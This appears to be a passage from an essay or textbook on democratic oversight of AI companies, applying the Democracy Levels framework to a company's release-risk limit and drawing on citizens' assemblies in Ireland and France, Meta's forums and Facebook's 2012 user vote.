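Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose the Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible*. It measures how much power an organisation gives to such a process, and is modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The table applies it to a company's limit on the risk from its releases.

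| Level | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after hearing a panel's recommendations |
| 2 | A panel, unless the company amends or vetoes its decision under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | A panel, whose decision binds the company |
| 4 | A panel, which meets automatically when a stated condition arises and whose decision binds the company |
| 5 | A public system that also decides when panels meet and how they work |

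Most AI companies' experiments reach only level 1. Ovadya and colleagues think Anthropic's 2023 consultation of about 1,000 Americans arguably reached it. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it deployed, but the company chose which principle to use. It could have reached level 2 by deciding beforehand how it would accept or reject the results. Meta's Community Forums are also at level 1. One of them brought together more than 1,500 people in four countries in 2023 to discuss chatbots.

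The level measures how much power a body has, not how democratic it is. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, reaches level 4 on individual posts because its rulings bind Meta. But it was not designed to represent the public, and its advice on wider policy is not binding. The Cambridge board was also at level 1, but the council adopted its advice, so it had more influence than many bodies with greater formal power.

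Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for handing over a decision when it burdens outsiders, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The example release clearly meets the first two conditions but may not meet the third, because it carries only 0.1 expected deaths and a good assembly can cost millions. Setting a limit for every frontier release would easily meet the third condition, and Ovadya and colleagues list safety thresholds for release among the decisions that might qualify.

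Setting a general limit would also make an assembly's slowness matter less. Cambridge took about seven months to go from a moratorium to a law, whereas OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra two months after the original. An assembly could not examine each model at that pace, but it could set a limit once and revise it every year or two. Ovadya and colleagues argue that better methods could make such processes faster. But somebody else would still have to check each model against the limit, and assembly members would depend on experts to explain the risks. If the company chose the experts and wrote the question, it could influence the answer without vetoing anything.

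A lottery gives foreigners a chance to take part, which no national election does. In 2021 organisers selected 100 people from around the world for a Global Assembly on climate change. But a purely random group of that size would include at least one Kenyan only about half the time (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰), because Kenya has about 0.7 per cent of the world's population. The teacher also could not remove a member who represented her badly. The assembly had no power over any government, and most of the people it was meant to reflect never heard of it.

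Assemblies have had the most effect where someone with authority acted on their advice. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a judge recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion in 2017. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter". But the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them, and the convention's members had no way to hold him to his promise.

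Companies can also make binding promises with conditions that are almost impossible to meet. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its rules and promised to obey the result if at least 30 per cent took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88 per cent opposed a set of changes that included ending such votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required some 300 million voters, and the company went ahead with the changes.
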